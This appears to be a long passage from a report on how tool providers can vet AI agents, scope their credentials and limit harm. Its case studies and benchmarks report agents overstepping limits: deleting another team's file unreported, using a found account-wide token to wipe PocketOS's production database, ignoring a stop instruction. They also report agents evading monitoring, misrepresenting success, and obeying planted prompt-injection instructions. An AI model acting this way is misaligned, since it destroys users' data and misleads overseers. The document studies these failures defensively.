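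| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Nothing, but honest operators use it | Whether the name is true |
| Signed request | The sender had the operator's secret key, and nobody altered the signed parts | Who the user is, and whether somebody stole the key |
| Agent ID, if protected against copying | The same instance has called before | Whether its model or instructions have changed |
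| Token from a user | Somebody with the user's login approved the access | Whether the user wanted this particular action |
| Proof of code | The approved program ran | How the program will respond to new text |

If a hidden line in the plumber's invoice has hijacked the agent, its request for £1,800 can still pass every check in the table.

### Finding someone who can answer for the agent

An agent can't be sued or pay compensation, so the provider needs to link it to a person or company that can. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding, which involves verifying someone's identity and then attaching it to the agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without revealing the owner's name to every passer-by. A trusted intermediary could similarly hold the user's name and release it only when necessary, for instance to someone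 bringing a legal claim.

Binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as thousands. Chan and colleagues cite a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and using fake accounts to stream it. The scheme would have been far more expensive to run if each account had needed a verified person behind it.

Banks already do something similar under "know your customer" rules. They verify each customer's identity, find out who owns or controls a corporate customer, ask what the account is for, and watch for transactions that don't fit. Security companies now sell "know your agent" services based on the same idea. Otsuka and colleagues mention Vouched, which extends these identity checks to software, and HUMAN Security, which examines an agent's origin and delegated authority to judge whether it is an authorised agent or a malicious bot. They find that these products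 use incompatible credentials, so an agent that has passed one company's checks may have to start again with another's.

The comparison with banking works for the operator and the user, who have company records and passports. It works less well for the agent, because no government issues identity documents for agents, and an operator can replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions overnight and keep the same name. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols can show an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether that permission was valid or who is legally responsible for the agent. They want a legal registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

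That would be excessive for many tools. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and that any store of identity data may leak. A payment provider needs a verified customer, but a weather service doesn't need to know who its users are. For tools between these two, the provider could accept an intermediary's confirmation that a real person is responsible, without learning that person's name.

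### Reviewing purpose and security

A provider that knows who runs an agent can ask the operator what the agent is for and therefore which permissions it needs. Its security questions should include where the operator stores credentials, how the operator separates a user's instructions from text written by third parties, which actions need the user's approval, and whom the provider can reach at any hour.

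Operators have an interest in giving reassuring answers. Chan and colleagues therefore propose certificates, in which an auditor or another party vouches for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without supervision, and how it handles sensitive data. But they also describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing any of the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Companies that people would otherwise distrust gain the most from a certificate, so a lax certifier will attract untrustworthy customers. Before relying on a certificate, a provider should find out what the certifier tested, on which version of the agent, and what would cause it to withdraw the certificate.

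### Cheating scores as an entry test

Test scores could make admission quicker and more consistent. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each score across 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

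According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A provider has good reason to take a gap this large seriously, especially if its customers share a system, as the teams in the example did.

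However, the average can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. If that scenario resembled the provider's tool, the 20% figure would be more relevant. The score also describes a model in Gray Swan's tests, whereas the provider will deal with an agent that has its operator's own instructions, tools and safeguards. A signed request doesn't normally prove which model the operator is using. A model that never cheats may still obey a planted instruction, which the tracker measures separately, or help a dishonest user.

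It is uncertain how well behaviour on one kind of task predicts behaviour on another. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues for a link, and InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. A low cheating score may be less informative than a high one. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on an earlier version of the model that now leads Gray Swan's table. With its cyber safeguards switched off, that version carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated security exercises more often than two older OpenAI models did. OpenAI may have improved the model since, but a provider of industrial controls shouldn't infer from a low cheating score that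 an agent will do only what it is authorised to do on a technical network.

Rates in real use can also differ from rates in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, which come from tests that count any cheating.

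So a provider could use a public score to screen out the worst models, then test the agent on a copy of its own tool filled with invented data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, urges evaluators to check transcripts for cheating, because an agent may appear to have completed a task when it has not. The provider would need many runs. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that handles 10,000 agent tasks a day would have about 100 failures a day.

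### Agreeing conditions of access

A review covers the agent only as it was at the time. The provider should therefore require the operator to give notice before changing the agent's model, purpose or owner, and should decide which changes call for a new review. Replacing the model probably does, while fixing a spelling mistake in a menu does not. The provider can also reasonably require the agent to identify itself in every request, and the operator to keep records of what users approved, report security incidents by a fixed deadline, and not lend its access to other companies. The provider needs the right to suspend access if the operator breaks these conditions.

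Some operators, however, would rather enter through a customer's account than sign anything.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on this problem concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release not to use its AI products in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

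Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. A company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

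On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws and temporarily barred its agents from Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Chesney relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). Power Ventures, whose service brought people's social media accounts together, was liable under the CFAA because it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though its users had agreed to the access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused Chesney's order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

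On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took that word to mean a person. They regarded the assistant as a tool and the shopper as the person who accessed Amazon. On the evidence before the court, all requests came from the shopper's browser, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. In Power Ventures, by contrast, the court had focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for using an agent. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

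The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort. Ropes & Gray advise that a court might reach a different result if an operator's own servers contacted the website. They also list claims that remain possible, including breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property, such as a server). These claims can succeed even when a claim under the CFAA fails. LinkedIn, for example, lost an appeal under the CFAA against hiQ, a company that had copied public profiles, but the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ then accepted a permanent ban and a judgment for $500,000.

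On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider the decision (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case returned to the trial court. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals court something that was contradicted by its own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The allegation could matter a good deal because the August ruling depended on evidence about how Perplexity's system works.

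The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents in, and the Ninth Circuit specifically said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with users. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent broke the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Relying on those terms is awkward for Amazon, because its clearest contract is with the shopper and few shops want to sue their customers. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, worries that if such terms become more common, people could break them without knowing. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has stated its wishes so clearly.

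### Who loses when a provider refuses

Amazon objects to Muse on both security and commercial grounds. According to Constantin, Amazon says that the agent doesn't identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalised features of its shopping pages. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords, which it keeps in secure storage. Both companies could be right about the credentials, since a system can store a password without showing it to the model. Meta could resolve the first two objections by having Muse identify itself and arranging delegated access, but the third would remain however safe Muse became.

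Perplexity made the competition argument in its appeal, claiming that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Amazon had broken competition law, but it concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon replies that food delivery apps respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and that shopping agents should do the same. This comparison is fair for a small shop with competitors nearby, but less convincing for the world's largest online marketplace, whose refusal removes much of what makes a shopping agent useful.

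Blocking agents can leave some users unable to shop alone, such as people who can't easily use a mouse or read a crowded page. Broad legal rights to exclude software could also affect journalists and researchers. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that liability of the kind Amazon sought would discourage their work.

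Admission standards can have similar effects even when a provider applies them honestly. The seven best models in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a provider that set its limit at 4.1% would exclude every other company's models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were among the worst performers, but a small clinic may want one so that it can keep patients' data on its own computers. A two-person company may also have to pay the same audit fee as a large operator that can spread it over millions of users.

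The clearest sign that a rule is self-serving is that the provider exempts its own agent. If a shop requires signed requests, an outside audit and a low cheating score from an outside agent such as Muse, its own assistant should meet the same standard.

### Open, reviewed and invitation-only access

| | Open | Reviewed | Invitation-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may enter** | Any agent with valid access from a user | Operators that meet published conditions | A few operators the provider chooses |
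| **Cost** | Low at entry, but more spending on monitoring and fraud | Assessors' time, and new reviews after major changes | High for each operator, though there are few of them |
| **Privacy** | The provider collects little extra data, but unknown companies may handle users' data | The provider learns more about operators and perhaps users | The provider collects the most about each operator, but fewer companies handle users' data |
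| **Protection** | Depends almost entirely on limits and checks on each call | Excludes anonymous and careless operators, but not hijacked agents | Allows the closest testing, but excluded users may share their passwords |

Password sharing can undo much of the benefit of a strict policy, as banks learned in October when they found agents inside customer accounts. A provider that offers agents no legitimate way in may get the same agents anyway and know less about them.

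Most providers can set different access policies for different parts of their service. A bank could let any agent look up branch opening hours, review operators whose agents read balances, and invite only a few operators to have their agents make payments while it learns how often things go wrong. A supplier of pump controls has a much stronger case for invitation-only access, because it has few customers and a mistake could injure someone. When a provider reviews operators, it should publish its conditions, set a deadline for decisions and explain any refusal, so that a small operator can fix the problem and apply again.

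## Issuing credentials that carry only the permission needed

After admitting an agent, a provider has to choose what kind of credential to give it. That choice largely determines how much damage the agent can do if it makes an error or is hijacked, and whether the provider can revoke the agent's access without also revoking the customer's.

| Credential | What it proves | How narrowly the provider can limit it | How fast the provider can revoke it |
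|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | The caller knows the customer's password | Hardly at all, because the agent looks like the customer | As fast as it can reset the password, which also disconnects the customer's other software |
| Static key | The caller has a copy of a key issued to an account | As far as the provider's key system allows, which may be no further than the whole account | At once, but every program that shares the key stops working |
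| Delegated token | A user approved this operator's software for certain scopes | To particular actions and data, one service and a period of time | At once if it checks each call against its records, otherwise when the token expires |
| Token bound to one machine | The same, and the caller holds a secret key kept on that machine | The same | The same, but a stolen copy is useless without the key |

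A static key, often called an API key, is a long string that a provider generates for a program. It usually works until somebody deletes it, and it doesn't show which user requested an action.

To keep a stolen token from working on another machine, the provider puts a fingerprint of the operator's public key into it. The operator's software keeps the matching secret key on its own machine and signs each call with it, and the provider checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce that signature. Because the token is bound to the key rather than to the machine, storing the key in a security chip that never releases it gives much better protection than storing it in a file on disk.

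### Delegating access with OAuth

Services normally issue delegated tokens through OAuth, the standard behind the "connect your account" pages on many websites. Suppose a user wants an agent to read the invoices in their bookkeeping service.

1. The operator's software generates a random secret and computes its hash, a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the original. It opens the bookkeeping service's approval page in the user's browser and sends along the hash, its own ID and the scope it wants, "read invoices".
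2. The user logs in on that page, so the operator never receives the password. The page shows the operator's name and the scope, and the user approves.
3. The service sends the browser back to the operator's software with a code that works once and soon expires.
4. The software returns the code together with the original secret. The service hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 1. Somebody who intercepted the code would fail here, because they don't have the secret.
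5. The service issues an access token, which might last an hour. It may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.
6. The software attaches the access token to every call. If the agent tries to delete an invoice, the service refuses, because the token covers only reading.

Refresh tokens save users from approving the same connection every hour, but they are far more valuable to a thief than access tokens. A provider can reduce the risk by replacing the refresh token each time the software uses it. If somebody later presents an old token, the provider knows that two parties have copies, so it can cancel the connection.

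*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, finds that OAuth works well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and the user is present. OAuth works less well when the agent works across companies' systems, continues for hours after the user has left, or serves several people with different permissions at once.

### How the Model Context Protocol uses it

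MCP's software kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), so its defaults affect many providers. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorisation optional. A server that uses it over the web refuses any call without a token. The refusal gives the address of the authorisation server, which issues the tokens, and should also list the scopes that the call needs. The operator's software then identifies itself, preferably with a web address where the operator publishes its details, and goes through the six steps above.

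The software must also name the MCP server it wants the token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other service. Without this rule, a malicious recipe server could use a token it received from an agent to access the bookkeeping service. MCP servers also must not forward a caller's token to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding can bypass rate limits and cause the second service's logs to show the wrong caller.

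An agent can start with permission only to read. When it first tries to change something, the server refuses and lists the extra permissions, or scopes, required, and the software asks the user to approve them. This follows the principle of least privilege, but two other rules can give the agent more permission than it needs. If the first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the software requests everything on the server's published list. Whenever the software returns for more, it should also request its old scopes again, so the token becomes broader with each new approval, and the exchange has no step for dropping scopes the agent no longer needs. A provider can limit this by including only basic scopes in the published list and making risky ones expire within minutes.

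The specification does not apply to MCP servers that run on the user's computer and communicate with the agent directly. These servers take credentials from the computer's settings, where any other program, or an agent, may find them. In a roadmap updated on 16 November, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens, and that authorisation assumes a person is present with a browser. Its maintainers plan to finalise rules for bound tokens and for agents with their own identities. They have moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and describe the roadmap as their current thinking, with no firm commitments.

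### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job for PocketOS in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

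According to a post on Bubbles, the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also permitted deleting production data. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, recounts that a single call deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

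Railway later recovered the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. PocketOS didn't know at first whether it would get anything back, so it began rebuilding its records by hand.

Railway offered four levels of access. A token could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment, such as staging. The fourth level was OAuth, which grants specific permissions that a user approves. The token in the file had account-wide access, the broadest level. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

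But a narrower token of the same kind might not have helped. As Abdelwahab describes them, the first three levels limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A project token for managing domains in production might still have allowed the deletion of the production database. Railway could have offered a token that could only change domains, made the narrowest level the default and given tokens an expiry date. It could also have delayed the deletion, as its dashboard already did by holding deleted volumes for 48 hours. After the incident, Railway extended this delay to deletion calls from software.

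Railway now recommends its MCP server to people who use agents. The server issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects the agent can access, and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, or bypass the server if it finds an old account token on disk. Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

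PocketOS shares the blame, since it gave an agent free access to a machine that held a powerful token. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision, and that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers. A provider that promotes agents will struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee one using whatever token it found.

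### The theft of the Drift tokens

No agent misbehaved in the theft involving Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Drift's owner, Salesloft, connected the chatbot to each company's Salesforce account, which stored customer records, and kept the OAuth tokens for those connections.

Salesloft's investigation found that an attacker had used the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025 (SecurityWeek, 2025). From there the attacker explored Salesloft's systems, got into Drift's Amazon Web Services cloud environment, and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in that environment.

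The attacker used the tokens from 8 to 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker counted the records in each Salesforce account, then exported users' details and customer support cases, in one example requesting up to 10,000 cases in a single query. The attacker then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other services. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

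One of the victims was the internet company Cloudflare. Salesforce Ben reports that the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted credentials into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It saw no sign that anybody had used them, but replaced them all.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two products but didn't mention a theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The attacker had also taken tokens for hundreds of other services that work with Salesloft's products, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, so each of those providers also had tokens to revoke.

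Larsen and colleagues stress that the theft didn't result from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesforce nevertheless accepted the calls, and it or its customers could have set conditions that a thief would have struggled to meet. A chatbot that collects sales leads has little obvious need to export support cases. Salesforce could also have tied the tokens to Drift's own servers. Google published 20 network addresses linked to the attack, and 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides where its users are and that a chatbot company would have no reason to use for these calls.

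Bound tokens would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the secret keys somewhere safer than the tokens. An attacker who controls the operator's servers may be able to make validly signed calls from them until somebody notices. Even then, a token limited to creating leads would have exposed much less.

### What a scope leaves out

A sensible scope can also allow misuse, because a permission such as "send email" doesn't specify the recipient, the purpose or the task. If an attacker planted an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger, a token for reading and sending email would let the agent do it.

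In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe a tool call by seven features: the chain of people and software whose authority it relies on, the operation, its target, its details, the scope, the time and session, and the evidence of where the instruction came from. An ordinary scope such as "send email" specifies the operation and little else. They therefore argue that a provider should authorise each call when it arrives, because a valid credential shows only who is calling. They treat prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorisation, in which a stranger's text causes the agent to act with the user's authority.

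They also point out that checking calls one at a time isn't enough. An agent may be allowed to look up a customer, but 10,000 permitted lookups amount to copying the database. They regard the lack of limits on such totals as one of the main gaps in current systems.

### Rewriting a broad scope

Suppose a letting agency asks an AI agent to email October's rent statements to its 40 tenants. The agency could give the AI agent full access to its mailbox, or ask the mail service for a credential with narrower permissions.

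| | Broad scope | Narrow scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | Read, send and delete | Send |
| **Recipients** | Anyone | The 40 addresses on the tenant list |
| **Attachments** | Any file | Files in the "October statements" folder |
| **Number** | No limit | One message to each tenant |
| **Expiry** | When the agency revokes it | 6 p.m. today |
| **Acting for** | The agency | The employee who set the task, through this agent |

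If somebody hijacks the agent and tells it to forward the agency's correspondence to a stranger, the token's narrow scope stops it from reading the mailbox or emailing the stranger. But the agent could still send one tenant's statement to another. To prevent that, the agency would have to pair each file with an address, and the token would then authorise 40 particular messages and leave the agent almost nothing to decide.

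That works for rent statements but not for an instruction like "answer today's enquiries", because nobody knows the recipients in advance. The mail service could instead let the agent reply only to people who had written to the agency that day. This rule is looser, but it still keeps the agent from writing to anyone who hasn't contacted the agency.

Standard OAuth scopes are short labels that can't express most of this. The Rich Authorization Requests extension, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, lets software request access with a structured description of the actions, the data and any other fields the provider defines. The user approves that description, and the provider checks each call against it. However, the provider has to build those checks, and two mail services may define their fields differently, so the operator has to adapt its software to each. Payment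 companies are developing signed mandates that do a similar job for purchases.

### Tokens that name the agent and its tools

An agent that uses a customer's login, or a token that names only the customer, appears in the provider's records as the customer. South argues that agents should prove they are acting on a user's behalf instead of impersonating the user. OAuth already supports this through token exchange, in which the operator's software presents the user's token and the agent's own credential and receives a token that names both. If the letting agency's AI agent emails the wrong tenant, the log shows both the employee and the agent, and the provider can suspend the agent without locking out the employee.

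Limiting permissions becomes harder when an agent passes part of the job to other agents. Each should receive less authority than the one before, but South finds no clear mechanism for reducing authority along the chain. MCP's maintainers list token exchange and narrower authority for these agents among their plans.

An agent may also gain new abilities after a provider has approved it. In Zhou (2026), *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, an agent approved to write and test code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials remain valid. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's full list of tools into its certificate. The provider would compare this with a hash of the tools the agent has when it calls, and refuse access if the two differed. The basic version of the check takes about 97 microseconds.

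For closed-source tools, though, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier could change a tool's code without triggering the check. The method also might not have protected PocketOS, because the agent there made an ordinary web request with a token it had found and may not have needed any new tool.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's view

A credential vault stores passwords, keys and tokens outside the agent. When the model requests an action, separate software takes the credential from the vault and attaches it to the call. The model never receives the credential, so a planted instruction can't make the model reveal it.

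OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, keeps its credentials in a configuration file. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found that if a user exposes OpenClaw's control page to the internet by mistake, outsiders can read the whole file, including every credential. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a quick search revealed hundreds of exposed servers.

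A vault can hide a broad credential from an agent without limiting what the agent can do with it. If PocketOS had kept its token in a vault that attached it to any request to Railway, the agent could still have deleted the database without seeing the token. To prevent that, the vault would have needed a rule that released the token only for changes to domains. Such a rule can make up for a provider that offers only broad keys, but it applies only to calls that pass through the vault, so a copy of the key in an old file still carries all its permissions.

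A vault also concentrates risk, as Drift's store of tokens did. Its operator should keep the encryption keys in a separate system and delete a credential when the customer disconnects the service.

### Do fine scopes make users approve everything?

If a provider asks users to choose among dozens of permissions, many will approve all of them to get on with their work. South expects that as agents multiply, people will face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex. Other users will decline requests with too many scopes, as MCP's security guidance warns. Railway's experience also supports the objection, since it offered narrower tokens and the customer ended up with the broadest.

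The objection is valid for long permission lists and constant prompts. If an agent makes 200 calls a day and each takes ten seconds to approve, the user spends more than half an hour a day on approvals. MCP's fallback of requesting every published scope makes this worse, because it relies on users to cut down an excessive list.

But a narrow token doesn't have to mean more questions. The letting agency's employee could approve one sentence, "Send October's statements to our 40 tenants, today only", and the software could turn it into the six limits in the table. MCP's guidance recommends requesting commonly combined scopes in one step, so that the user doesn't meet a series of refusals. An employer can also set the limits for all its staff, so that they don't have to decide anything. When the user does have to choose, the narrowest workable option should be the default, and the broadest should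 take extra effort to select.

Narrow credentials work less well for a personal agent that handles whatever comes up, because neither the user nor the provider knows in advance what the agent will need. A provider could reasonably give such an agent fairly broad permission to read low-risk information and ask for the user's approval before it sends, pays or deletes anything. Some users will approve every request, so the provider also needs limits that don't depend on their attention.

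### What data-security law already requires

Data-security laws require companies to protect the data a credential gives access to, and sometimes the credential itself, but they generally don't specify how providers should design a credential's scope.

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that decide how to use personal data, and companies that process it for them, to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. The risks include accidental destruction and unauthorised disclosure, so where the GDPR applies, the article can cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS or a theft like the one at Drift.

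In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed millions of people's data. It held that a breach doesn't in itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation controlling the data must prove that its measures were appropriate. This is easier for victims than a negligence claim. The rule may help them less against a hosting company, because the host's customer usually controls the data.

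The US has no general federal law on data security, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats seriously inadequate security as an unfair business practice. In 2015 an appeals court upheld its power to do so in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, which the FTC had accused of allowing easily guessed passwords, among other failings. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the laboratory company LabMD because the order demanded reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do.

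The FTC's Safeguards Rule is more precise. It requires mortgage lenders and other financial companies that aren't banks to limit authorised users to the customer information they need for their duties. This is least privilege, though the rule doesn't use the term. But the rule defines an authorised user as a person, so it may apply to the employee who runs an agent and not directly to the agent.

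California requires businesses to take reasonable care of residents' personal information, which includes an email address combined with the password to an online account. A stolen OAuth token may give a thief access to the same account, but because it isn't a password, it may fall outside this part of the definition, although the records in the account may qualify separately. A provider should still protect tokens as carefully as passwords. It should also record why it gave each agent its permissions, since a regulator or court may later ask it to justify them.

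## Setting limits, delays and human approval

An agent with a token for sending payments can send the wrong payment. The provider can limit the harm by building safeguards into the tool, such as a daily spending cap, a pause before a deletion takes effect, or a request for a person to confirm. The provider's software enforces these safeguards, so they work even if the agent has misread its task or is following a stranger's instructions. Telling the agent to be careful is much less dependable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when told to.

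The 2026 *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes securing agents as a responsibility that model developers, deployers and users share. Tool providers should share it too, because they can refuse a call regardless of what the others have done.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Researchers measure prompt injection by planting instructions in material that an agent reads and counting how often the agent follows them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write one piece of outside material, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took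 a specified harmful action and its final message gave the user no hint of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that worked by calling tools, at 4.8% on average, compared with 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange because the attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for.

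Those models are now old. In September, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan had built from its competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. Against most other companies' models, they succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts.

The numbers depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's July results and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks. Fable 5.1 did far worse against a stronger automated attacker, which had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios, had 200 tries at each, and succeeded at least once in 38 of them. Anthropic regards this as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to have such advantages. All the successes came after a filter had passed the request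 to an older Claude model.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports that attacks during long office tasks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The model that does best in one test may not do best in another.

Even the lowest of these rates is a problem for a provider with many customers. Suppose a fraudster emails the same doctored invoice to 100,000 people whose agents read their mail. At 0.1%, about 100 agents would obey and send the payment provider well-formed calls with valid tokens. Operators can lower the rate with their own filters, but a provider can't tell whether an operator has switched them on. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, three Claude models running behind such filters each resisted all 720 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also found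 that the attacks that had beaten the most robust model worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, and concluded that training models to resist isn't enough.

### Read-only access

An agent that can only read can't send money, delete a file or move a valve. Read-only access is enough if its job is to answer questions or prepare a report. Otherwise a person has to carry out each change, which takes time and may remove much of the reason for having an agent.

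Microsoft avoids some of this burden in the system that runs its cloud network. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company's agents can inspect network devices but not change them. When an agent finds a fault, it requests a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, tested and approved in advance. The agent can choose a repair but can't invent one. Over eight months, the company recorded no unauthorised changes, and the system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate requests. These results come from Microsoft employees evaluating their own system. The count of unauthorised changes also excludes authorised mistakes, such as running an approved playbook on the wrong fault.

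Read-only access does not prevent leaks. A hijacked agent can read a customer's bank statements through one provider's tool and send them out through another's. Read-only tools therefore need a cap on how much an agent can read, too.

### Caps on amount and rate

A cap limits the total damage without anybody having to recognise an attack. The largest possible loss before somebody notices is

L = a × r × t

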